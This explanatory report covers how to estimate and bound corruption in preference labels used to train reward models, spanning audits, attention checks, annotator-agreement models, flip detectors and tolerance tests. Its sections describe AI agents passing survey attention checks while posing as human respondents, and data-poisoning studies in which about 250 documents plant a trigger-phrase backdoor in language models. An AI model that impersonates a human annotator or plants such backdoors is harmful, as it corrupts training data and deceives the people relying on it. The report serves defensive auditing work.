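The hidden checks separated the groups better, by 11 points instead of 7, though with 45 people in each condition the difference could be due to chance. Neither check comes close to sorting good labels from bad ones. People who failed a hidden check still got about four in five of the other pairs right, and those who passed got one in 13 wrong.

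Two checks are also easy to pass by luck. Someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing both, but only a 0.1% chance of passing ten. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred checks. They also prove that when a bonus depends on passing, extra checks help less than ordinary statistics suggests, because annotators can reduce their effort until they only just pass.

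Audit items need answers that are known with certainty, and they must look like normal work. Liu and colleagues find candidates by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then review them. Such items are good for catching inattention but are a poor test of judgement on difficult questions. If the reward model learned from annotators who prefer fluent wrong answers, it may select pairs whose "known" answer is wrong, and the check would then penalise annotators who answer correctly.

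Seeded items stop working once annotators recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how workers flag questions that recur from a small pool. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can work together to identify such questions and then give them extra attention. An annotator who answered every seeded item carefully and clicked at random on everything else would appear perfect, even though half their ordinary labels were corrupted. The team therefore has to keep replacing the seeded items, which makes auditing more expensive.

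### Labels written by AI

Standard attention checks offer little protection against AI systems that answer in a person's place. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of these checks.

Other tests do better. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people they had met in person. They kept five, including one that analyzes typing patterns and one that hides instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Every commercial agent that ran with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people. When the researchers used the five tests on seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed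 ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.976, the Rogan-Gladen formula converts these figures to estimates of about 4% and 40% AI respondents. Both estimates are uncertain. They could be too high, because Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person, and people can fail a test for other reasons, such as pasting in text. They could also be too low, because the tests caught only 67% of the runs in which a person helped one of the commercial agents.

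The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew them and could practise against them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so it would have lost money. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them. The most effective test analyses typing patterns, but annotators labelling preferences mostly click, so it can be used only if they also write something, such as a reason for their choice.

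Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the result because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

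Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a language model for help. One author works for Prolific and another has advised it.

People who copy a model's choices may be the greater concern for preference labels. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. All these figures come from surveys, so they may not apply to annotators on long contracts.

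A language model may do better than a tired person on seeded items with obvious answers, so labels copied from one could score unusually well on the check. An AI judge built on a similar model may then approve that model's mistakes when it audits the data. Human specialists who work without language models are better auditors in this case.

### Labels that arrive after the audit

An audit covers only the labels that it could have sampled. Suppose a team audits 1,000 of the first 50,000 labels and finds 20 errors. The upper limit on the error rate is 2.9%, or about 1,450 corrupted labels. If the supplier then replaces some of the annotators, this limit doesn't apply to the next 50,000. Allowing for 1,450 corrupted labels in the first half, the budget of 5,000 leaves room for 3,550 in the second, an error rate of 7.1%. The team needs a new sample to check whether the rate is below that.

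Spreading the audit over the whole collection period avoids the problem without more work. If 4,000 labels arrive a day for 25 working days, the team can audit 40 a day, again 1,000 in total. A fault that swaps the buttons for half a day would affect about 20 of that day's 40 audited labels, and the specialists would see the jump at once if most of the pairs are clear. A team that also publishes a new 95% limit every week should make each one stricter, because the chance that at least one of 20 independent limits is wrong could be as high as 64%.

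Reusing an old human sample to correct an AI judge on new labels is risky because the judge's bias depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 25% of a new batch. Prediction-powered inference with full weight subtracts the old bias of 4.5 points and gives 20.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula accounts for this dependence and gives 26%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason when the error rate may have changed.

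The formula still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If the new annotators make subtler mistakes and the judge catches only half of them instead of three-quarters, the true rate is 42%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of this assumption failing. On biology questions, an AI judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for another. Applying the same correction to both models reversed the sign of the estimated difference in their accuracy, and the interval excluded the true value. A fresh human-checked sample from each new batch would reveal such a change, provided it is large enough to re-estimate the judge's error rates.

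## Estimating error rates without trusted answers

Some teams can't audit their labels because trusted answers cost too much or nobody can say who should supply them. They can still study how often annotators disagree, or which labels a trained model fits poorly. But the labels alone aren't enough to set an upper limit on arbitrary contamination, so any estimate made this way depends on an assumption about how the errors arise. Different assumptions can lead to very different estimated error rates from the same data.

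### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs, every pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently gets a share e of the pairs wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

and therefore

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73%, which is common for preference data, implies an error rate of about 16%, or about 16,000 of the 100,000 labels in the running example. An error rate of 84% would produce the same agreement rate, so the calculation also assumes that people are right more often than wrong.

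Now suppose 10% of the pairs include a fluent wrong answer that misleads both annotators. They agree on all of these, so 73% agreement overall means they agree on 70% of the other pairs. That implies an error rate of 18% on the other pairs and about 27% overall.

Pairs that are hard to judge could also produce this figure without any corruption. If every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, two clean labels on the same pair agree 73% of the time. They also agree 73% of the time if 54% of pairs are exact ties and the rest are obvious. Agreement of 73% is therefore compatible with 0, 16,000 or 27,000 corrupted labels, and measuring it more precisely doesn't help choose between them.

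### The Dawid-Skene model

The formula gives both annotators the same error rate. If their rates differ, one agreement figure can't determine both, but adding a third annotator provides enough information to find all three rates. Suppose annotators A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent and all three are right more often than wrong, A, B and C must have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively.

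The Dawid-Skene model extends this idea to many annotators who each label only some of the items. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The model treats the right answer to each item as unknown and gives each annotator an error table, which lists how likely they are to give each possible label for each right answer. For preference pairs, the table contains two error rates, one for when the left-hand answer is better and one for when the right-hand answer is. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer has error rates of 0% and 100%.

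The usual way to fit the model alternates between the answers and the tables:

1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use the tables to recompute the probability that each answer is right, which gives reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose A picks the left-hand answer while B and C pick the right-hand one. With error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, these labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the left-hand answer is better and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if the right-hand answer is. A's label almost outweighs the other two, so the model gives the majority's choice only a 51% chance of being right. The next round of step 2 then counts this pair as 0.51 of an error for A and 0.49 of an error each for B and C.

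*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares majority voting with the Dawid-Skene model on datasets with known answers. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, majority voting got 10.3% of the answers wrong and Dawid-Skene got 7.3% wrong. On about 19,000 items from the Text Retrieval Conference, Dawid-Skene again did better than voting, which got 34.9% wrong, but it still got 30.0% wrong.

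Even unlimited data determine the error tables only under certain conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that it is enough for three annotators to label many of the same items, for each one's answers to depend on the right answer (unlike those of someone who clicks at random), and for their errors to be independent once the right answer is fixed. Reversing every right answer and every table would still fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. The alternating procedure can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

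The basic model ignores that some preference pairs are harder to judge than others. Some extensions add a difficulty parameter for each item, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the data determine the parameters of these larger models.

In the running example, each comparison has only one label, so the team would first have to collect more. Two extra labels on each of 1,000 pairs would give those pairs 3,000 labels in total, or 15 for each of the 200 annotators. That is too few to estimate a separate error table for each. Asking a few annotators to label the same 1,000 pairs would work better, but the team would learn little about the others.

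### Why shared errors break the model

In the earlier case, 10% of the pairs mislead everyone and the true error rate is 27%. Any two of the three annotators agree on 73% of the pairs, so the calculation gives each of them an error rate of 16%. The estimate is too low because the model counts a fluent wrong answer as correct when all three annotators choose it.

A fourth annotator barely helps. All four would agree on 50.0% of the pairs, compared with 49.6% if they made independent errors at a rate of 16%. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of pairs and still wouldn't establish the error rate. If the 10% were instead easy pairs that everyone got right, the pattern of agreement would be exactly the same, but the true error rate would be about 17%.

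Checking labels against an outside reference can show that annotators' departures from it are correlated. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to compare 200 pairs of electronic band structures, and checked their choices against a numerical score for flat bands. If two experts departed from the score independently at rates e₁ and e₂, they would disagree with each other on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the comparisons. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than this.

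That count could arise simply because some comparisons are harder than others. After accounting for difficulty, Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score lacks. A team that trusted the score over the experts would interpret the same pattern as an error the experts share.

Ibrahim and colleagues also describe methods that group annotators whose errors are related, such as people with the same training. These methods did better than ordinary Dawid-Skene in a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups. They might help if 50 of the 200 annotators in the running example copied the same language model, but if the same fluent answers misled all 200, no group would be left to contradict the rest.

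### Asking the same person twice

Asking annotators the same questions again later measures whether they are consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (the same person gives the same answer again), reproducibility (other people give that answer too) and accuracy (the answer matches a standard). A repeat test measures only stability, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score.

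In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave the same analysis more than 99% of the time when a phrase recurred. The expert treats this as an upper bound on consistency, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label the same way. Language models can be more consistent than people. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), GPT-4o and a human annotator each labelled the topics of news articles twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.93 and the person about 0.80. An annotator who copies labels from a language model could therefore pass a repeat test more easily than one who labels honestly.

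Inconsistency is more informative on obvious pairs, because even clean labels vary on close ones. An annotator who makes independent slips on 10% of obvious pairs will repeat their choice 82% of the time, so a repeat rate of 82% suggests a slip rate of 10%. This estimate may be off if annotators remember their first answers and repeat their slips, or if they get bored in the second round and make more slips than in the original work.

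### Flips that look like weak preferences

Suppose clean labelling would favour the better answer with probability s, and random errors then flip a share ρ of the labels. The recorded labels favour the better answer with probability

(1 − ρ)s + ρ(1 − s) = (1 − 2ρ)s + ρ

The table shows the effect of flipping 10% of the labels.

| True reward gap | Clean labels for the better answer | After 10% flips | Gap that the flipped data imply | Share of labels for the worse answer that are flips |
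|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 0.40 | 15% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 23% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 | 69% |
| 6.2 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 | 98% |

If every pair has a gap of 0.5, data with 10% of the labels flipped look exactly like clean data with a gap of 0.40, however many labels the team collects. The flips can be detected only on obvious pairs, where they limit agreement with the better answer to 90%. If careful people would choose a coherent answer over gibberish 99.8% of the time and the annotators choose it 90% of the time, the flip rate is about 10%.

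This estimate assumes that flips are equally common on close and obvious pairs. If annotators mislabel 20% of close pairs but no obvious ones, agreement on the obvious pairs stays at 99.8% and the estimated flip rate is zero.

Finding individual flips is harder still. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that even the best rule misclassifies a single label with probability 1/(1 + eᵈ) when the true reward gap d is known and each label is as likely to be flipped as not. This probability is 38% at a gap of 0.5 and 5% at a gap of 3. Recovering every flip requires gaps of order log n for n labels. For 100,000 labels, log n is about 11.5, and at that gap only about one in 100,000 clean labels favours the worse answer.

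### Labels that a trained model contradicts

Many methods train a model on the labels and flag those to which the model assigns low probability. Researchers usually test these methods by flipping some labels on purpose and counting how many of the flipped labels the method flags.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assumes that each item has one right class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class. The method predicts each item's class with a model that was not trained on that item. For each class, it then averages the predicted probability of that class over the items labelled with it. It counts an item as probably mislabelled if the item's predicted probability for another class is at least that class's average.

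In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 20% of the images had wrong labels. The method found 86% of these errors, and 67% of its flags were correct. Per 1,000 images, that is 172 of the 200 errors plus about 85 false alarms. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, people checked 500 flags from a variant of the method. Only 58% were real problems of any kind, including images that fit several classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors this approach flags in CIFAR-10 don't match the ones people recognise.

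The assumption that each item has one right class fits photographs better than preferences. Suppose every comparison in the running example has a gap of 0.5, no label is corrupted, and the better answer comes first half the time. A perfect model gives the better answer a probability of 62%, and the average probability it gives to the recorded label is about 53% in each class. Confident learning would therefore wrongly flag all 37,800 labels that favor the worse answer.

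Influence functions estimate how much each training label contributes to errors on a test set, so they need some answers that the team treats as correct. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) used them to find almost 90% of the flipped labels on images of handwritten digits, and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the others. The method separated flipped from unflipped labels much less clearly on chest X-rays. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the approach can detect annotators' biases in preference data.

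### Detecting flips in preference data

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assumes that a logistic function of a pair's features predicts the chance that its label was flipped. The researchers flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, choosing pairs with a function of the same general type, but gave the detector only the answers' lengths. The estimated probabilities clearly separated flipped pairs from the rest. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, the model trained with FA-DPO predicted 71% of clean test labels correctly, compared with 52% for ordinary DPO.

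That test was favourable because the researchers had first removed pairs with similarly scored answers, where flips are hardest to detect. The guarantee described earlier needs the right flip model, and a second theorem shows that training finds that model if the learned preferences are already right. Neither result guarantees success when the flip model and the learned preferences both start out wrong. For example, if annotators genuinely prefer short answers, a flip model based on length could wrongly count those preferences as flipped labels.

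*PLC-DPO* (2026) scores each pair by how strongly the policy contradicts its label. When 20% of the labels were deliberately flipped, a random flipped pair scored higher than a random unmodified pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average score was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unmodified ones. Since there were four times as many unmodified pairs, they accounted for about 62% of the total score.

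RW-DPO, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 reverses the label. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. In simulations, RW-DPO flagged flipped labels far more precisely than other recent correction methods. Its guarantee of finding flipped labels assumes that the first fit points in roughly the right direction and that reward gaps grow faster than log n. Collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't widen these gaps.

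All these methods can treat what the model has learned as correct even when it is wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tries to avoid this by training two reward models that filter each other's data. But if most annotators make the same error, both models will learn it and may then flag the annotators who were right.

### Why a count of flags is not a corruption rate

The number of labels a method flags often depends on a setting. In some of the cleaning methods that Yeh and Li tested, the user chooses the number directly. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), three detectors checked 870,000 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, or 0.9%, while at least one flagged 392,954, or 45%. Reversing the labels that all three flagged barely changed the accuracy of a model trained on them.

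Detectors also flag some clean labels, and in real data these are hard to tell from errors. *RLTHF* describes human errors as mixed in with hard-to-label pairs. Yeh and Li found that two of their detectors disagreed mostly when the answers were of similar quality.

Planting flipped labels in a dataset lets us measure how many of them a detector catches, but not how often it flags clean labels, because the other labels contain an unknown number of real errors. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the planted flips and 12% of the other labels. If the other labels are all clean, their corruption rate is zero and the false-alarm rate is 12%. If the detector never raises a false alarm, the corruption rate is 12%/60%, or 20%. It could be higher still if real errors are harder to detect than planted ones.

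Okabe and colleagues estimate the error rate directly instead of counting flagged labels. They fitted a reward and a model of label reversals together to 3,504 expert labels, and estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed, while 21% of the votes disagreed with the numerical score. This estimate covers only labels that the fitted reward can't explain, so it leaves out any mistake that the experts share and the reward has learned.

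| Method | What it estimates | Corruption it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | A common error rate, if errors are independent and every pair has a right answer | Errors that both annotators share |
| Dawid-Skene | An error table for each annotator | Errors that most annotators share |
| Asking the same person twice | Inconsistency | Mistakes the person repeats |
| Agreement on obvious pairs | The rate of random flips | Errors confined to close pairs |
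| Flip rate fitted together with a reward | The share of labels that the reward can't explain | Errors that the reward has learned |
| Confident learning | Which labels are in the wrong class, and how many | Errors that the model reproduces |
| Influence functions | Which labels cause errors on a test set | Errors that the test set shares |
| FA-DPO | The chance of a flip, given chosen features | Flips unrelated to those features |
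| PLC-DPO and RW-DPO | Which labels the policy contradicts | Flips on close pairs, and errors that the policy has learned |

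## Testing how many corrupted labels a model tolerates

A team that can't show that its labels meet a given corruption budget can instead work out its tolerance, which is the largest number of corrupted labels that would still leave its result acceptable. It then checks whether an audit can rule out a larger number. Suppose the tolerance is 12,000 of the 100,000 labels in the running example. If an audit shows that fewer than 10,000 are corrupted, the result is still acceptable, even though the corruption rate could be almost twice the 5% budget.

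Arithmetic gives the tolerance in the simplest case. When 52% of the labels favour answers from model A over answers from model B, A's lead survives either Huber contamination below 4% or chosen flips below 2%, as calculated earlier. There is no such formula for a trained language model, so a team has to estimate the tolerance by experiment or prove a bound on it. The team also has to say in advance what result it will accept, for example that the model still picks the right answer in 70% of trusted medical comparisons.

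### Flipping extra labels and retraining

Researchers most often test this by flipping a share of the labels on purpose, retraining the model and plotting its performance against that share. Chance affects both the flips and the training, so each point on the plot needs several runs. The test set also has to be large. With 500 trusted comparisons, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which could hide much of the accuracy lost to the flipped labels.

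Published results vary widely, so a tolerance measured on one task may not carry over to another. *When Human Preferences Flip* cites a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that flipping 10% more of the labels can lower a model's win rate by 30%. But in the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, flipping 40% of the labels at random only modestly harmed ordinary DPO.

Newer experiments mostly compare training methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested the GAPO method on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. One test flipped labels at random, and another chose pairs by length so that the flipped labels rewarded shorter answers. In both tests, GAPO predicted test labels more accurately than other robust methods. When 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback were flipped at random, GAPO's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was slightly higher than the next-best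 method's 27.4%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, used flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. Rates this far apart can be used to rank training methods, but they are too coarse to identify a tolerance of 4%. A team would need its own runs at rates such as 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% to do that.

Wang and colleagues also propose raising the tolerance with a loss that corrects for random flips. They prove that it leads to the right solution if the true flip rate is lower than the rate the user enters, so a user would need only an upper limit on the flip rate. However, they assume that without noise the better answer always wins. In the running example, a reward gap of 0.5 means that the better answer wins only 62% of the time without flips. Correcting for 20% flips would then inflate the estimated gap to 0.87. Correcting for 40% would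 push it towards infinity, because under the model agreement can't exceed 60% at that flip rate.

Most of these experiments change only the labels, not the answers. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) justifies this focus by citing a proof that ordinary DPO is robust to noise in the answers. But flipping labels doesn't test how well a model tolerates an attacker who can deliberately rewrite answers.

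The plot also doesn't start at zero corruption, because datasets such as HH-RLHF and TL;DR contain errors before anyone flips a label, as *RLTHF* points out. Suppose 8% of a dataset's labels are already random flips and a researcher flips another 20% at random. The point marked "0%" is then really at 8%, and the point marked "20%" is at 24.8%, because some of the new flips undo old ones.

The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra errors, which helps predict how a worse batch of labels would affect the next model. To estimate the effect of errors already in the data, one has to extend the curve below zero added errors, which works only if the existing errors resemble the added ones.

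A model that tolerates random flips may not tolerate as many chosen ones, because random flips do much less harm. In the example where A has 52% of 100,000 labels, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave A with about 50,400, and A would still lead in more than 99% of runs. An adversary could put B ahead by flipping 2,001 labels. Flips that follow a pattern in real data can also have large effects, as when Movva and colleagues flipped 1,000 LMArena labels that favoured unsafe answers.

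A careful team would therefore also flip labels in patterns it considers plausible, such as only labels on one topic, all labels from a few annotators, or only pairs in which the worse answer is more fluent. The team would measure the model's tolerance for each pattern and report the lowest. This result is still only an upper limit on the true tolerance, since an untested pattern could do more damage.

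### The smallest set of labels that reverses a conclusion

A team can search directly for the most damaging labels instead of trying patterns. The goal is to find the fewest labels whose removal would reverse a conclusion. This test applies to errors already in the data, because if removing 50 labels would reverse the result, then 50 bad labels could have produced it.

Trying every possible set would take far too long. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use a shortcut for rankings of language models, which websites such as Chatbot Arena compute by fitting a Bradley-Terry score for each model to people's votes:

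1. Fit the scores to all votes and pick two models whose order matters, starting with the closest pair.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between their scores.
3. Remove the votes that contribute most to the gap.
4. Fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed.

Checking about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The table shows how many removed votes were enough to change which model ranked first.

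| Ranking | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

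On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such surprising results have a large influence on a Bradley-Terry fit. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. For comparison, Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five places.

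A small reversing set doesn't show that the labels are bad, because a few results can always decide a near tie, and the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA basketball games, removing 17 games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

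The method confirms each reversal by refitting, so the reversals it reports are certain, but it may miss smaller sets of labels that also reverse the result, so its counts are only upper limits on the size of the smallest such set. Removing a label also has less effect than flipping it. In the 52% example, B takes the lead after 4,001 removals or 2,001 flips.

Specialists could check the labels that the search identifies. Finding those labels correct is conclusive only if no other set would also reverse the result. On Chatbot Arena, two particular votes decided first place, so checking them would be informative. In the 52% example, any 4,001 of the labels for A would reverse the result, so finding one such set correct would give little assurance that the result is right.

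These results concern rankings that give each model one score. Each check on a reward model or a fine-tuned policy would require retraining a network with far more parameters, and estimates of each label's influence could be much less accurate.

### Certified tolerances

Retraining and searching can show that a result fails at some number of corrupted labels. Showing that it holds at every smaller number requires a proof, because there are too many possible sets of corrupted labels to test them all. A certified tolerance comes with such a proof.

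*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives such proofs for models that update after every data point. Each new point has probability ε of coming from an adversary who has watched all the training so far. Earlier proofs, going back to at least 2017, covered adversaries who corrupt a dataset once, before training begins.

As a simple case, suppose a running estimate of an average moves a small step towards each new rating. An adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the ratings, but no bad rating can be more than 1 away from the true average. In the long run, the adversary can shift the expected estimate by at most ε. A team that accepts a shift of 0.03 therefore has a certified tolerance of 3% corrupted ratings, whatever the adversary does.

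For more complicated updates, Bose and colleagues assign a number, λ, to every possible state of the model. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so adding the expected change in λ to the loss at each step doesn't change the average. They compute the largest value this sum could take for any state of the model and any bad data point, and the average loss can't exceed that value. Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, but they restrict λ to quadratic functions so that a computer can find a good one.

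They computed certificates for corruption rates from 1% to 5%, which would be 1,000 to 5,000 labels in the running example. Most of the tests used image classification, but one used a reward model for HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. That model was trained on ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, and its score is a weighted sum of 30 features taken from BERT, an older language model. In the image tests, simulated attacks always did less damage than the certificates allowed.

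Bose and colleagues tested corruption rates only up to 5%, and they did not establish that a model tolerates that rate. A user can find a tolerance by choosing an acceptable loss and finding the highest corruption rate whose certificate stays below it. The calculation also treats an existing dataset as the clean distribution, but a team that doubts its labels has no clean dataset to use. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, so their certificates don't cover fine-tuned language models.

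### When harm doesn't follow the percentage

Stating a tolerance as a percentage assumes that the same percentage does similar harm in a larger dataset. Two studies of data poisoning, where someone plants training examples to create a particular behaviour, show that this assumption can be wrong, though neither study is about preference labels.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the first, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to give each one a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase is in the prompt. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models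 had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

In fine-tuning, too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so a test of average performance would not have revealed the backdoor. Further training on clean data slowly weakened it in some tests.

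If preference labels worked the same way, a 5% budget would protect less as a dataset grew, because it would allow 5,000 bad labels out of 100,000 but 500,000 out of ten million. A random audit of fixed size would also become less likely to find any of a fixed number of bad labels. If 250 labels are bad, an audit of 1,000 labels has an 8% chance of missing all of them in a dataset of 100,000 and a 98% chance in a dataset of ten million.

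The evidence on preference data is less clear. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the prompt. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including those on preference data, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. So it is unknown whether the number of poisoned labels or their share matters more.

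In the second study, *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data made the harm worse. Fine-tuning a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model showed the unwanted behaviour in 72% of its responses to prompts with the trigger. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were poisoned.

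Their explanation is that a model can't learn from poisoned data alone which feature of the examples predicts the behaviour, and that clean examples without the trigger provide the contrast. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none, and the model needed at least about 500 poisoned examples however much clean data it received. The experiments covered two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on data the researchers constructed.

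Ordinary annotator errors have no hidden trigger, so their effect may well depend more closely on the percentage of corrupted labels. Still, a tolerance measured on one mixture of labels won't necessarily hold after a team adds clean labels or merges two datasets. Clarke and colleagues conclude that testing a suspicious part of the data on its own can miss its effect in the full dataset. A team worried about deliberate poisoning should test the final mixture and check for hidden behaviours separately from average accuracy.

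### Learning from a small trusted set

If the audit limit is above the tolerance, the team can also try to raise the tolerance. Robust methods generally need clean data to outnumber bad data, but Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a few trusted data points can sometimes remove this requirement. They assume that at least a share α of the data is genuine, where α can be well below one half, and that the rest can be anything.

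The approach has two stages. The first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list can be short because bad points that resemble the genuine ones can't shift the answer far, while bad points that look very different form separate clusters. When estimating an average, the list has about 1/α entries. The second stage uses trusted data to choose from the list, and the number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

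Suppose the 200 annotators fall into four groups of 50. One group works carefully, and each of the others follows a different bad habit, such as always preferring the longer answer. The team trains a reward model on each group's labels and tests all four on trusted labels. The careful group's model matches 90% of the trusted labels, and each of the others matches 70%. If the models' mistakes are independent, the team can identify the best model about 98% of the time with 50 trusted labels and more than 99.9% of the time with 100, even though three-quarters of the annotators are unreliable.

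The example assumes that the team already knows the groups. The theory doesn't require this, but its guarantees are weak for linear classification with the logistic loss, the problem closest to reward modelling. Charikar and colleagues call their general bound for this problem "essentially vacuous", because a model that gives every answer the same score already has a loss of only 0.69. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that there can be far fewer trusted points than dimensions, but that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which led to large final errors.

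The trusted labels must include questions on which the candidate models disagree, or the team can't use them to tell the models apart. If the team uses its trusted labels to choose a model, it also needs fresh trusted labels to measure how good that model is, because the chosen model's score may be partly due to luck.

### Wording the claim

Suppose the team wants to announce that its labels are guaranteed to show which model people prefer. Model A is preferred in 52% of the 100,000 labels, so the tolerance is 4% under Huber contamination. The specialists found 80 errors in 1,000 audited labels, which gives an upper limit of about 10%, or 10,000 corrupted labels. The audit doesn't support the guarantee, because slightly more than 4,000 labels from a bad source could account for A's whole lead.

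The team can use the lower limit of the audit's interval to decide whether a larger audit is worthwhile. With 80 errors in 1,000, the lower limit is 6.4%, so the true rate is very probably above 4% and a larger audit is unlikely to bring the upper limit below 4%. With 4 errors in 100, the upper limit would be the same but the lower limit would be 1.1%, so a larger audit might still bring the upper limit below 4%.

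For the audit of 1,000 labels, the evidence would support this wording:

Of 100,000 labels, 52% favour model A. Specialists found clear errors in 80 of 1,000 randomly chosen labels, so the overall error rate is probably between 6.4% and 9.9%. A bad source that supplied slightly more than 4% of the labels could account for A's lead. The labels and this error rate therefore do not establish which model people prefer.

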